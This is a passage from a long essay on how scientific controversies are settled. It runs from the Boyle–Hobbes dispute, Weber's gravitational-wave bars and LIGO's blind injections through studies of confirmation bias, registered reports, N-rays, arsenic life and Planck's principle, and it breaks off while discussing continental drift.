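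The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that these experiments were not really public, because the Royal Society chose who attended. He also said the pump leaked, so Boyle could not claim to have emptied the globe. More fundamentally, he argued that reasoning comes before experiment, since an experimenter needs it to choose and interpret observations. He wanted natural philosophy to start from definitions and compel agreement as geometry does. He had lived through the English Civil War and thought tolerating disagreement was dangerous, whereas Boyle offered gentlemen a way to disagree politely.

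Shapin and Schaffer argue that Boyle won partly because his rules for settling disputes suited England after the restoration of the monarchy. They conclude that Hobbes was right, meaning that knowledge, like the state, is a product of human action. Their history shows that people had to invent the scientific report and agree on whose word counted. But better pumps resolved Hobbes's complaint about leaks.

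The French sociologist Bruno Latour described persuasion as recruitment. In *Science in Action* (1987), he argued that authors strengthen a claim by tying it to allies, including earlier papers, instruments, funders and companies that want to use it. A sceptic then has to oppose all of them, and may need a rival laboratory to do it. Latour also held that nature cannot be used to explain why a controversy ended, because scientists disagree about what nature is like until it ends. His account explains why dissent becomes difficult. It is weaker at explaining why allies stay, since people drop a claim that repeatedly fails when they use it.

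### The experimenters' regress

In the early 1660s the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens built his own air pump and got a result that Boyle's account did not predict. Water that he had purged of air stayed up in its tube when he pumped the air out of the globe around it. Boyle's side suspected that the pump was faulty, but in 1663 Huygens came to London and produced the effect there. Until then, they had judged his pump by whether it gave the result they thought correct.

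Collins made this the centre of his work on science. On his account of a 1975 paper by Collins, a scientist whose result others fail to repeat will say that they did the experiment badly. The scientist can go on saying so almost indefinitely, because experimenting is a skill and the only direct sign of skill is getting the right result. When nobody knows what the right result is, the argument goes round in a circle, which he named the experimenters' regress:

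1. To find out whether an effect exists, researchers need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that finds the effect if the effect exists, and finds nothing if it does not.
3. To tell whether their detector is good, they therefore need to know whether the effect exists.
4. But that is what they built the detector to find out.

The circle does not arise everywhere. Collins also studied a scientist called Harrison, who struggled to build two lasers of a known type despite plenty of experience and good contacts. Harrison always knew whether he had succeeded, because a working laser of this type could vaporise concrete.

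### Joseph Weber's bars

Nobody had such a test for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts when massive bodies accelerate. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a tonne, which a passing wave should cause to vibrate very faintly. Heat also makes the cylinder vibrate, so he set up a second one at Argonne, near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and counted the moments when the vibrations in both jumped at once. To estimate how many matches chance would produce, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again.

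In 1969 Weber announced that the bars were jumping at the same time too often for it to be chance. He later reported that the events followed a daily cycle and were most frequent when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. James Levine of IBM said this pattern did the most to persuade him and others to build their own detectors. The pattern later disappeared, and it should have worried them from the start. Gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours, not 24.

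According to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010), about ten groups tried to repeat Weber's results and none succeeded. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Levine and his IBM colleague Richard Garwin had found no signals in 18 days, and that Anthony Tyson of Bell Labs had found none in three months. Weber also reported about 1,000 times as many events as calculations from Einstein's theory allowed.

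The regress let Weber answer his critics. Tyson's bar responded to waves of 710 cycles a second and Weber's to about 1,660, so Weber could say that Tyson had searched at the wrong frequency. Most of his critics analysed their data by a method that worked best for short pulses, and Weber came to argue that the real pulses were longer.

In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) recalls driving 5,000 miles across North America in 1972 to interview scientists about the dispute, and returning in 1975, when almost nobody except Weber believed the claim. He thinks the critics' results were ambiguous, since each could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. He gives the decisive role in ending the dispute to Garwin, who was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, after which others did the same.

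According to *The Emergence of Gravitational Wave Science* (2016), Weber lost his funding from the US National Science Foundation in 1987 but kept working on his bars until he died in 2000, still sure that he had detected many events.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, and that Garwin's forcefulness is not needed to explain the rejection. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin 2010) describes how the critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, which they then found. Weber's method of analysis could not find such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. The critics also exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. When they applied Weber's preferred method to their own data, they still saw no effect.

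Weber made mistakes too. He admitted that a programming error had produced false matches between his detectors. On another occasion he reported matches between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. No wave could have caused those matches, so his procedure could find a signal where there was none.

Critics also suspected Weber of adjusting the threshold, the size of jump that counted as an event, until he got a good result. Garwin and Levine used a computer simulation to show that this could produce a false signal. In 1976 Weber and his colleagues published evidence that the excess persisted across a range of thresholds, and nobody replied. Franklin takes the silence to mean that Weber had lost all credibility in the field. This also fits Collins's account, since physicists dismissed the new evidence because of who offered it. They had reasons to distrust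 Weber, but they did not examine this defence.

Collins answers Franklin that calibration need not have ended the dispute, because someone can always question whether the substitute signal behaves like a gravitational wave. Weber could have rejected the critics' electrical pulses as a test, and even his own earlier calibration with Joel Sinsky, which used the gravity of a vibrating bar to shake a nearby detector. Collins adds that he never called the critics irrational or said that replication was impossible. Franklin accepts that the case is unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that the substitute signal raises no such doubts in most experiments.

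Collins is right that Weber could blame the other groups' experiments, but that explanation became less plausible as the failed replications mounted. Suppose that waves as strong as Weber claimed were arriving, and that each of six other groups had a 50% chance of missing them through some fault of its own. The chance that all six would miss them is 1 in 64. If there were no such waves, all six would almost certainly see nothing, so the likelihood ratio is about 64 to 1 against Weber.

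The regress matters most if the groups shared a mistake. If there was a 10% chance that they had all misunderstood what a real pulse looks like, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1. The critics reduced that chance by searching for long pulses as well as short ones. Such evidence could make Weber's claim very improbable without forcing him to give it up.

*The experimenters' regress*, a 2002 article by Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras, makes a similar point from the history of philosophy. They see Collins's argument as a return of ancient scepticism, and think moderate sceptics had already answered it by settling for good arguments when certainty is not available.

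Franklin and Collins stopped insulting each other long ago, and in a joint 2016 chapter they agree that social factors play some part in whether scientific results are accepted. They still disagree about whether to trust interviews or published papers, and about what people like Garwin intended.

### A fake signal and a real one

By the time Weber died, physicists had strong evidence from another source that gravitational waves exist. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a spinning dead star that sends out regular radio pulses, in orbit around a companion. The orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's formula predicted for a pair losing energy as gravitational waves. Kennefick (2014), in *Relativistic Lighthouses*, points out that theorists had argued since the 1950s about whether such pairs emit waves at all. He thinks the discovery at first made the argument fiercer,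 and that this helped to end it. Colleagues can tolerate a few doubters for decades while little depends on the answer, but when more people have a stake, everyone comes under pressure to take a side.

Detecting the waves on Earth took much longer. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has two sites in the United States, where lasers measure tiny changes in the lengths of two perpendicular arms. LIGO's members worked with those of Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, and agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to test everyone else.

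On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal, which the team nicknamed the Big Dog. The analysts knew it might be fake and spent six months checking it. They calculated that noise would produce such a match only about once in 7,000 years. In an article for Nautilus, members of the team recall agonising over whether the title of their paper should say "detection", "discovery" or "evidence". They voted unanimously that the work was ready to announce. On 14 March 2011, before 300 people in California, they opened an envelope and learned the signal was fake.

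This was calibration, so Collins's objection still applies to part of it. The exercise showed that the team could find a wave of the shape that theory predicts, but it could not show that real waves have that shape. It did avoid the circularity in judging the analysts, because a few colleagues knew exactly what signal they had put in. Nobody had to settle first whether gravitational waves exist. The analysts got some details wrong, including the type of stars and their place in the sky. Within hours, LIGO traced these errors to two bugs in the software that had made the fake signal. Correct versions of the software gave the right answers.

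The possibility of a fake signal also affected people's motives. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe a scientist torn between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and going to bed because the signal was probably false. Each scientist had a reason to doubt whatever they were inclined to believe. The exercise also made the collaboration agree on its standards of proof before a real signal arrived.

On 14 September 2015, both LIGO detectors recorded the same brief, rising signal, about seven thousandths of a second apart, from two black holes merging more than a billion light years away. The team checked that nobody had planted the signal and announced the discovery in February 2016. *When spacetime vibrates* (2025) recounts that physicists recognised its importance at once, and three leaders of the work, Rainer Weiss, Barry Barish and Kip Thorne, shared the Nobel Prize in 2017.

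An essay on Shells and Pebbles (2016), a blog about the history of science, called LIGO's detection of gravitational waves a serious blow to the stronger forms of the sociologists' view. The detection counts against anyone who thinks that nature plays no part in closing a controversy, because the same field rejected Weber's claimed detections and accepted LIGO's, for which the evidence was far better. It does not refute Collins, whose rule concerns how sociologists should study beliefs, not which beliefs are true.

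Collins is also right about how most people were persuaded. Hardly any physicist outside the collaboration could have checked the signal with another instrument, and those inside it had to trust one another, as John Hardwig argued about large experiments. Collins describes what a scientist has witnessed directly as "tiny corks bobbing on a huge sea of trust". But outsiders had a reason to trust the team, which had earlier found a planted signal while knowing it might be fake. A social explanation of why people believed LIGO therefore does not weaken the evidence for its claim. Collins himself thinks governments should rely on the judgement of the people who know most, rather than treat both sides of a scientific dispute alike.

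On 17 August 2017 LIGO and Virgo detected waves from two neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, spiralling together. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the signal ended, and within hours telescopes found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away. Astronomers already trusted the satellite and the telescopes, for reasons that didn't depend on LIGO. Gravitational-wave physicists finally had independent evidence that their detectors worked, much as Harrison had with the vaporised concrete.

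## Do researchers try to refute their own claims?

LIGO's members let colleagues plant fake signals in their data because they knew how easily people see what they hope to see. Most researchers have no such check and are supposed to look for mistakes in their own work before a rival finds them, as Popper advised. Since about 1970, psychologists and sociologists have tried to find out whether they do.

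### The 2-4-6 puzzle

In 1960 the English psychologist Peter Wason told 29 volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. They announced the rule when they felt sure. People tend to guess something like "even numbers going up by two," try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear that both sets follow the rule, and announce their guess. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six volunteers got it right on their first announcement.

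The volunteers went wrong because of the sets they chose. Wason would say yes to 8, 10, 12 whether the rule were "even numbers going up by two" or "any increasing numbers". His answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two rules, so a hundred more sets like it would not change the odds. A volunteer who tries 1, 2, 3 learns something, because Wason would say no if her guess were right.

In *Psychology of the scientist*, Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977) compared how often 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 conservative Protestant ministers proposed experiments that could refute their own hypotheses when solving reasoning problems. The scientists reasoned no better than the ministers, who waited longer before offering a hypothesis and ran more experiments on each one. In a companion paper, *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) added that both groups mostly looked for confirmation, but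 that the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often. He also described a national survey in which over half the scientists failed to recognise the logic of refutation as valid.

This was a study of 45 people solving a puzzle that none of them cared about. A minister who tests guesses about numbers patiently may be less patient about testing a belief in the resurrection. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha also pointed out in 1987 that the puzzle makes a common habit, trying cases that fit your guess, look worse than it is. The habit fails here because Wason's rule was much broader than anybody's first guess. If his rule had been "even numbers going up by two, all below 20", a volunteer who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 20, 22, 24 would have learned that the guess was wrong. Eddington's eclipse expedition was this kind of test, and Einstein's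 theory could have failed it. So scientists may do useful tests without trying to refute themselves. Still, the study gives no sign that scientific training had made these scientists critical of their own ideas.

### Moon rocks

The scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks had careers at stake. Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed more than 40 of them four times each, mostly between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16. He writes in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that he wanted to find those who had committed to a theory of the moon before any rocks came back, and see whether the rocks would change their minds.

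The scientists kept naming the same three men as least likely to give up their pet hypotheses, and also named them as the outstanding scientists of the programme. They rated the three as biased, aggressive and rather rigid, and also as brilliant and extremely creative. Over three years, their colleagues saw virtually no change in the three men's positions.

Almost everyone in Mitroff's sample laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist. They told him that researchers gather all the favourable evidence they can without cheating, and that if they try to refute any theory, it is an opponent's. One said that no reputable scientist deliberately falsifies evidence, but that people unconsciously give less priority to data that go against them. Another admitted that "the statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe", because nobody listens to neutral ones. That may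 be why William Bragg sounded much surer in *Nature* than in his letters.

In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), which reports a sample of 42, Mitroff argued that Merton had described only half of the rules scientists live by, because each of his norms has an opposite that scientists also respect. The opposite of organised scepticism is organised dogmatism, under which a scientist should doubt other people's findings as strongly as she can and believe her own completely. Mitroff thought science needs both. Merton could account for scientists who break a norm while paying lip service to it, but his account does not cover the Apollo scientists, who defended their partiality as good for science.

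The scientists' defence may be self-serving, and Mitroff granted that many of their reasons could be rationalisations. His evidence about the three stubborn men also consists largely of the opinions of envious colleagues. One of the scientists warned that lunar physics was not typical, because theorists dominated it and nobody had been able to experiment on the moon until two years earlier. But even a field full of dogmatists would produce plenty of criticism if they were dogmatic about different things.

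### Laboratory meetings

Wason's volunteers worked alone, and Mitroff's scientists described their behaviour from memory. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four molecular biology laboratories and recorded the weekly meetings at which researchers showed each other their latest results.

More than half of the results surprised the researchers who produced them. They usually blamed the method first, suspecting a bad reagent or a wrong temperature, and began to question the hypothesis when the surprise recurred in a repeat or a related experiment. This order is reasonable because faulty equipment is more common than a false theory, but a researcher who follows it can explain away an awkward result for some time without noticing.

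Dunbar found that researchers alone with their data tended to settle on one interpretation, and that colleagues in meetings then offered others or asked for a control that would separate them. The colleague who asked Ines Moreau where her flasks had sat in the water bath did the same. The backgrounds of a laboratory's members also mattered. Two of the laboratories had trouble with proteins sticking to a filter. The one whose members came from several specialities solved the problem by discussion in a single meeting. The other, whose members all had similar backgrounds, took far longer to find an answer by trial and error.

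Dunbar watched real research as it happened, and he saw the first serious criticism come more often from a colleague than from the researcher who made the claim. He studied only four laboratories, all of them successful, and his presence may have put people on their best behaviour.

### Why other people's mistakes are easier to see

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for this in 2011, which they call the argumentative theory of reasoning. They argue that people evolved the ability to reason in order to convince others and to decide when to let others convince them, rather than to find the truth alone. Someone trying to convince others looks for arguments for her own side. She can start with a weak one, because it may be enough, and if it isn't, the listener's objection will show her what to fix. The listener has to be more careful, because she risks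 accepting something false. In a 2018 article for ProSocial World, Mercier and Sperber describe how groups benefit. Each member arrives with poor arguments for a private view, and the others reject the weak ones until somebody produces something better.

The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, but it is easier to test the claim that people judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) did so with a trick in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 Americans, recruited online, five short logic problems. In a typical problem, a shop sells apples among other things, and none of the apples are organic. Participants had to choose what follows about the fruit in the shop (the correct answer is that some of it is not organic) and write down their reasons. They then saw each problem again, along with their own answer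 and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds.

On one problem, the experimenters told each participant that she had given an answer she had not given, and presented her own answer and argument as somebody else's. Of the participants, 47% did not notice the swap, and 56% of those rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They judged these arguments fairly well, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for correct ones.

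Participants in the first experiment may simply have learned from seeing the problem twice. In a second experiment, with 174 people, Trouche and colleagues therefore asked for a quick intuitive answer first, and then for an argument with a chance to revise. Writing the argument hardly helped. On the problem that the experimenters would later manipulate, people abandoned 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, which is not a significant difference. The experimenters then presented people's own arguments on that problem as a stranger's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the bad arguments and 43% of the good ones.

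Some of this strictness was probably loyalty to an answer the participants believed was theirs. The gap between how often they accepted good and bad arguments is better evidence, because loyalty alone would make people reject both equally. The gap was modest, with people in the first experiment accepting 59% of the good arguments and 34% of the bad ones. One stranger's acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, and acceptance by three independent strangers would give about 5. The participants were also paid 70 cents to do logic problems and had no reputation to protect. Those who had answered correctly were more likely to spot the trick and so be left out of the analysis.

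Professional reviewers show a similar pattern. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney sent a made-up paper to 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal. The paper tested whether rewarding children for an activity later makes them lose interest in it, as critics of behaviourism claimed. Every copy had the same introduction and methods, but the results favoured the behaviourists in some copies and their critics in others. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results favoured the behaviourists and 2.4 when they favoured the critics.

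Because of a typing error, the paper's method section also described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the referees who read the welcome results mentioned the problem, compared with 71% of those who read the unwelcome results. Each group had only about 15 referees, so these percentages are imprecise. But they suggest that an author is badly placed to find the error in her own results, because she likes them more than anyone else does, and that a field in which everyone wants the same result will miss many errors.

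### Losing confidence in public

Authors know things that critics can't, such as which analyses they ran and left out. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in "power poses", the idea that a confident posture changes people's behaviour and hormones, and disclosed problems with her own well-known study. Her statement led a group of psychologists to invite similar statements from other researchers, as *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes. Contributors had to have lost confidence in the main result of a paper they had published, because of mistakes for which they took responsibility.

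Nearly everybody praised the Loss-of-Confidence Project. According to Social Science Space (2021), its organisers then spent more than a year collecting 13 statements, and sent repeated reminders.

Seven of the 13 described some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that comes out statistically significant. Stefan Schmukle had reported that the relative length of men's fingers was related to how masculine they unconsciously thought themselves. He had two tests of self-image and two ways of measuring fingers, and he published the only one of the four combinations that was significant. At the time, he had good-sounding reasons for thinking that this combination was the best one. If four tests are independent and there is nothing to find, the chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% threshold is about 19%. The chance was somewhat lower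 here because his measures overlapped.

Richard Lucas excluded some participants because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found that explanation compelling, but said he would never have looked for a misunderstanding if the results had come out as he wanted. Mahoney's referees similarly looked for faults in someone else's paper when they disliked its results.

Some authors learned of their mistakes from outsiders. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had found that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more often managers. Uri Simonsohn reanalysed the data with a better control for how common each name was, and the effect vanished. Julia Strand found her own error, but only when she tried to replicate her study. A delay in a computer timer had slowed people's responses in one condition and produced her whole effect.

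Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those cases were on the public record. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% felt they were not sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors. About 12% of the whole sample (38 people) described cases that would have qualified for the project. The respondents chose to answer a survey on the subject, so they may not be typical, but evidently many researchers do lose confidence in their own findings, and most of them do not say so in print.

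### When a journal commits itself first

Even if researchers rarely look for their own errors, journals can make it harder for them to avoid finding out. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that in a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. If the journal accepts the plan after review, it will publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and discuss the results properly. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

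Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Good guessing cannot explain a figure of 96%. By convention, researchers design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, so even if every hypothesis were true, about a fifth of the studies should fail to find support. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, make this argument about their own field, sports science, where earlier work had found support for more than 80% of hypotheses. In both fields, negative results must be going unpublished or being turned into positive ones.

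The registered format may not explain the whole gap. Many researchers use it to repeat findings they already doubt, and those tests would fail more often in any journal. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), a PhD thesis at Cardiff, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching cannot rule out that unusually careful people choose the format, and the thesis leaves the cause open.

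A weaker remedy is preregistration, in which researchers post their plan publicly but no journal reviews it first. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of the preregistered papers that had one, against 57% of the others, a difference they consider negligible in practice. When they compared the preregistered papers with the posted plans, they found that in 69% of those with a hypothesis, the plan contained no hypothesis or a different one, and apparently nobody had checked.

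Parapsychologists, who study supposed abilities such as telepathy, offer a useful comparison because those abilities may not exist. *Study preregistration*, a 2026 analysis of their papers, reports significant results for 47% of hypotheses that were not preregistered and 16% of those that were. If telepathy is not real, both rates should be close to 5%. In that case, the 47% is a rough measure of how often researchers can find support for a false idea when they are free to choose their analyses after collecting the data.

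### N-rays

In 1903, eight years after the discovery of X-rays, René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in eastern France, announced another kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after his city. He detected them by eye in a darkened room, where they seemed to make a small spark or a faintly glowing screen slightly brighter. Over the next year or so, dozens of scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect, and one reported that human nerves and muscles emitted the rays. Physicists in Britain and Germany tried to reproduce the effect and saw nothing. Blondlot replied that observers needed practice, which led to the kind of regress that Collins later described.

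In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and wrote to *Nature* about it. Blondlot showed him how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and read off the positions of the lines by moving a thin glowing strip across it. Wood removed the prism while the room was dark, and Blondlot still found the lines in the same places. A steel file held near the eyes was also supposed to sharpen eyesight by emitting rays. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, and the reported effect was the same.

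Blondlot was honest and, by his own standards, careful. He had made many measurements and tried many materials. But he judged each test by eye, knowing what he ought to see, so he would have reported the lines whether or not they were there. He could have checked this on any day of the previous year by having an assistant remove the prism at random without telling him.

Most physicists outside France dropped N-rays after Wood's letter, and French physicists soon followed. The French journal *Revue scientifique* proposed a test with identical-looking sealed boxes, only some of which held a supposed source of the rays. Blondlot declined, saying that the phenomena were too delicate and that everyone should form their own opinion. His position was much like that of the husband with the unopened envelope in Buchak's example. He never withdrew his claim that the rays existed.

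### Arsenic life

In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and her colleagues reported in *Science* that they had found a bacterium able to grow on arsenic instead of phosphorus. All known organisms need phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. Arsenic is just below phosphorus in the periodic table and behaves similarly, but chemists expected arsenic bonds in DNA to break quickly in water. The team took the bacterium from arsenic-rich Mono Lake in California and grew it in the laboratory with arsenic and no added phosphate. They concluded that it was building arsenic into its DNA. NASA, which had helped fund the work, presented it at a press conference.

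Within days Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, published a long criticism on her blog. The salts in the growth medium contained traces of phosphate, and she thought there was enough to explain the growth. She also said the team had not cleaned the DNA properly, so arsenic could have been stuck to the outside. The invented Osaka laboratory had the same trouble with manganese in its broth. Both problems made the evidence weak, because a bacterium that merely tolerates arsenic would have grown and tested much as this one did.

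In 2011, *Science* printed eight critical comments, along with a reply from Wolfe-Simon's team that their interpretation still held. The team also shared the bacterium with other laboratories, which let critics test the claim. Redfield grew it and worked with colleagues at Princeton to purify its DNA, posting her progress on her blog. They found no detectable arsenic in the DNA. A group in Zurich found that the bacterium tolerated arsenic very well but could not grow without phosphate. *Science* published both papers in July 2012, and biologists stopped arguing about the question.

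The authors did not change their minds. In July 2025 *Science* retracted the original paper, saying that the experiments did not support its main conclusion, though the journal did not suspect fraud. The authors stood by their data and argued that a dispute about what data mean is no reason to retract a paper.

The objection to retracting the arsenic paper had some merit. By the journal's new standard, Bragg's papers on gamma rays would have to be retracted too, though physicists learned from them. But the journal also had to consider other readers, such as a student or reporter who found the arsenic paper in 2024 and might not have known about the two refutations. Microbiologists had settled the matter 13 years before the retraction, without the authors' agreement.

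## Do sceptics change their minds?

The team that reported arsenic in bacterial DNA never accepted that critics had refuted the claim. This did little harm, because most biologists had doubted it from the start. Correcting an error is harder when most of a field believes it and has taught it for decades. If evidence cannot persuade these scientists, the consensus will change only as they retire and die.

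Max Planck, the German physicist who began quantum theory, wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up used to it. Kuhn quoted the remark when he compared a change of paradigm to a religious conversion.

Planck was recalling a dispute of the 1890s with the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and others, who wanted to base physics on energy and doubted that atoms existed. He had failed to persuade them that they misunderstood the flow of heat. But the dispute is a poor example of his principle. Around 1908, after Jean Perrin had measured the jostling of tiny particles suspended in water, Ostwald announced in print that he accepted atoms, and he lived until 1932. Planck had also doubted atoms as a young man, but he took up Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical methods in 1900 because he could not explain the radiation from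 hot bodies without them.

### Age and the acceptance of Darwin

Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked instead to "young and rising naturalists". In "Planck's Principle", a 1978 article in *Science*, the philosopher David Hull and his colleagues Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond checked whether he was right. They took 67 British scientists who were at least 20 years old when the book appeared and still alive ten years later, and looked for the date when each accepted that species evolve.

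About three-quarters of the scientists studied had accepted evolution by 1869. Those who had not were older on average, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Some of the converts were old and had a lot to retract. The geologist Charles Lyell had argued against evolution in his textbook for more than thirty years, but endorsed it in a new edition when he was about 70.

Nearly everyone in this sample grew up believing that species were fixed, so most of them must have changed their minds, and the field did not have to wait for the sceptics to die. The study tells us less about why they changed, because a letter announcing that its author now accepts evolution does not show whether he was persuaded by fossils or was following his colleagues. Hull and his colleagues counted only the belief that species evolve. Many of the converts still doubted natural selection, Darwin's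 explanation of how species evolve, and biologists did not agree on it until well into the twentieth century.

### When an eminent scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. For each paper from such a scientist's laboratory in the last five years of life, they used a library algorithm to find other papers on the same subject, by any author, and treated these as a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

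After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. Papers by other researchers rose by 8.6%, which after five years had fully offset the decline. Among these papers, the number ranked in the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

Most of the new authors had worked on other subjects, though Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's rivals within the subfield to take over. The newcomers brought in newer ideas from elsewhere and tended not to cite the star. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous name. The stars had not kept them out by controlling grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant panels and only three had been editors. The effect was larger where the star had been more eminent.

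Azoulay and colleagues think their results lend some support to Planck, but they measured who published on a subject, not what anyone believed. The newcomers had never been the star's opponents, and a further test suggested that their papers mostly did not overturn what researchers in the subfield already thought. Their total output did not rise, so they had moved from other work. The study shows that famous scientists influence which ideas other people pursue. It does not show whether those scientists would have listened to good evidence against their own ideas.

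Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, describe other evidence on Planck's principle as mixed. Their own study concerns novels, where no experiment can oblige a writer to drop a theme. In more than 23,000 works of English-language fiction from 1850 to 1940, they found that topics changed more because authors came and went than because authors took up new topics. The arrival of new authors mattered almost twice as much as the departure of old ones. Geologists, by contrast, did not need a new generation to accept that continents move.

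### The case against Wegener

Wegener, a German meteorologist, first proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass. Besides the coastlines, he had evidence from rocks and fossils. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that lived about 280 million years ago, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Layers of rock matched on the two sides of the Atlantic, which he compared to lines of print running across a torn newspaper. Glaciers had scratched the bedrock of South America, Africa, India and Australia, parts of which are now in the tropics. The scratches make sense if these lands then lay together near the South Pole.

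In 1926 American oil geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York, and most of the speakers were unconvinced. Charles Schuchert, a fossil expert at Yale, had moved plasticine continents around a globe and thought they fitted together badly. He explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had once crossed the ocean and later sunk. For anyone who believed in land bridges, *Mesosaurus* fossils were about as likely to turn up on both sides of the ocean whether or not the continents had moved, so finding them there had a likelihood ratio near 1. Wegener's answer was that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and can no more sink into it than an iceberg can sink in the sea.

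Wegener had no good explanation for what pushed the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge mathematician whose view of the crust most geologists accepted, calculated that these were about a million times too weak. Wegener also claimed that longitude measurements showed Greenland moving west by ten metres or more a year, but the measurements were wrong. Greenland and Europe are separating by about two centimetres a year.

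The sceptics were right about two of Wegener's arguments for continental drift, and had some reason to distrust the rest. But the lack of a known cause cannot fully explain why they rejected the idea. By the early 1930s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, which is close to the modern view, yet few geologists changed their minds. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Oreskes argues that American geologists had accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, before anyone could explain them. She argues that they objected largely to Wegener's way of working, which looked to them like advocacy, and to the conflict between drift and the methods they relied on in their research.

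Geologists who had seen the southern rocks were more sympathetic to continental drift. Reginald Daly of Harvard began to defend a version of it after visiting South Africa in 1922. The South African Alexander du Toit spent months in South America comparing its rocks with those at home, and became Wegener's leading supporter. Most geologists in Europe and North America had to rely on published descriptions, which they could doubt.

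### The stripes on the sea floor

The first new evidence came from magnetism. As lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction, so old lava records where the magnetic pole was when it formed. In the mid-1950s the British geophysicist Keith Runcorn used rocks of different ages to trace the pole's movement. At first he thought the pole had wandered while the continents stayed where they were. But North American and European rocks gave different paths, which came together if he closed the Atlantic. Since the pole cannot have followed two paths at once, he accepted in 1956 that the continents had moved.

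Runcorn's evidence persuaded few geologists. Most distrusted the method because they knew that rocks can lose or change their magnetism. In 1960 Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, suggested that new sea floor forms from hot rock at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward on both sides. He called his paper an essay in "geopoetry", and he had no decisive test.

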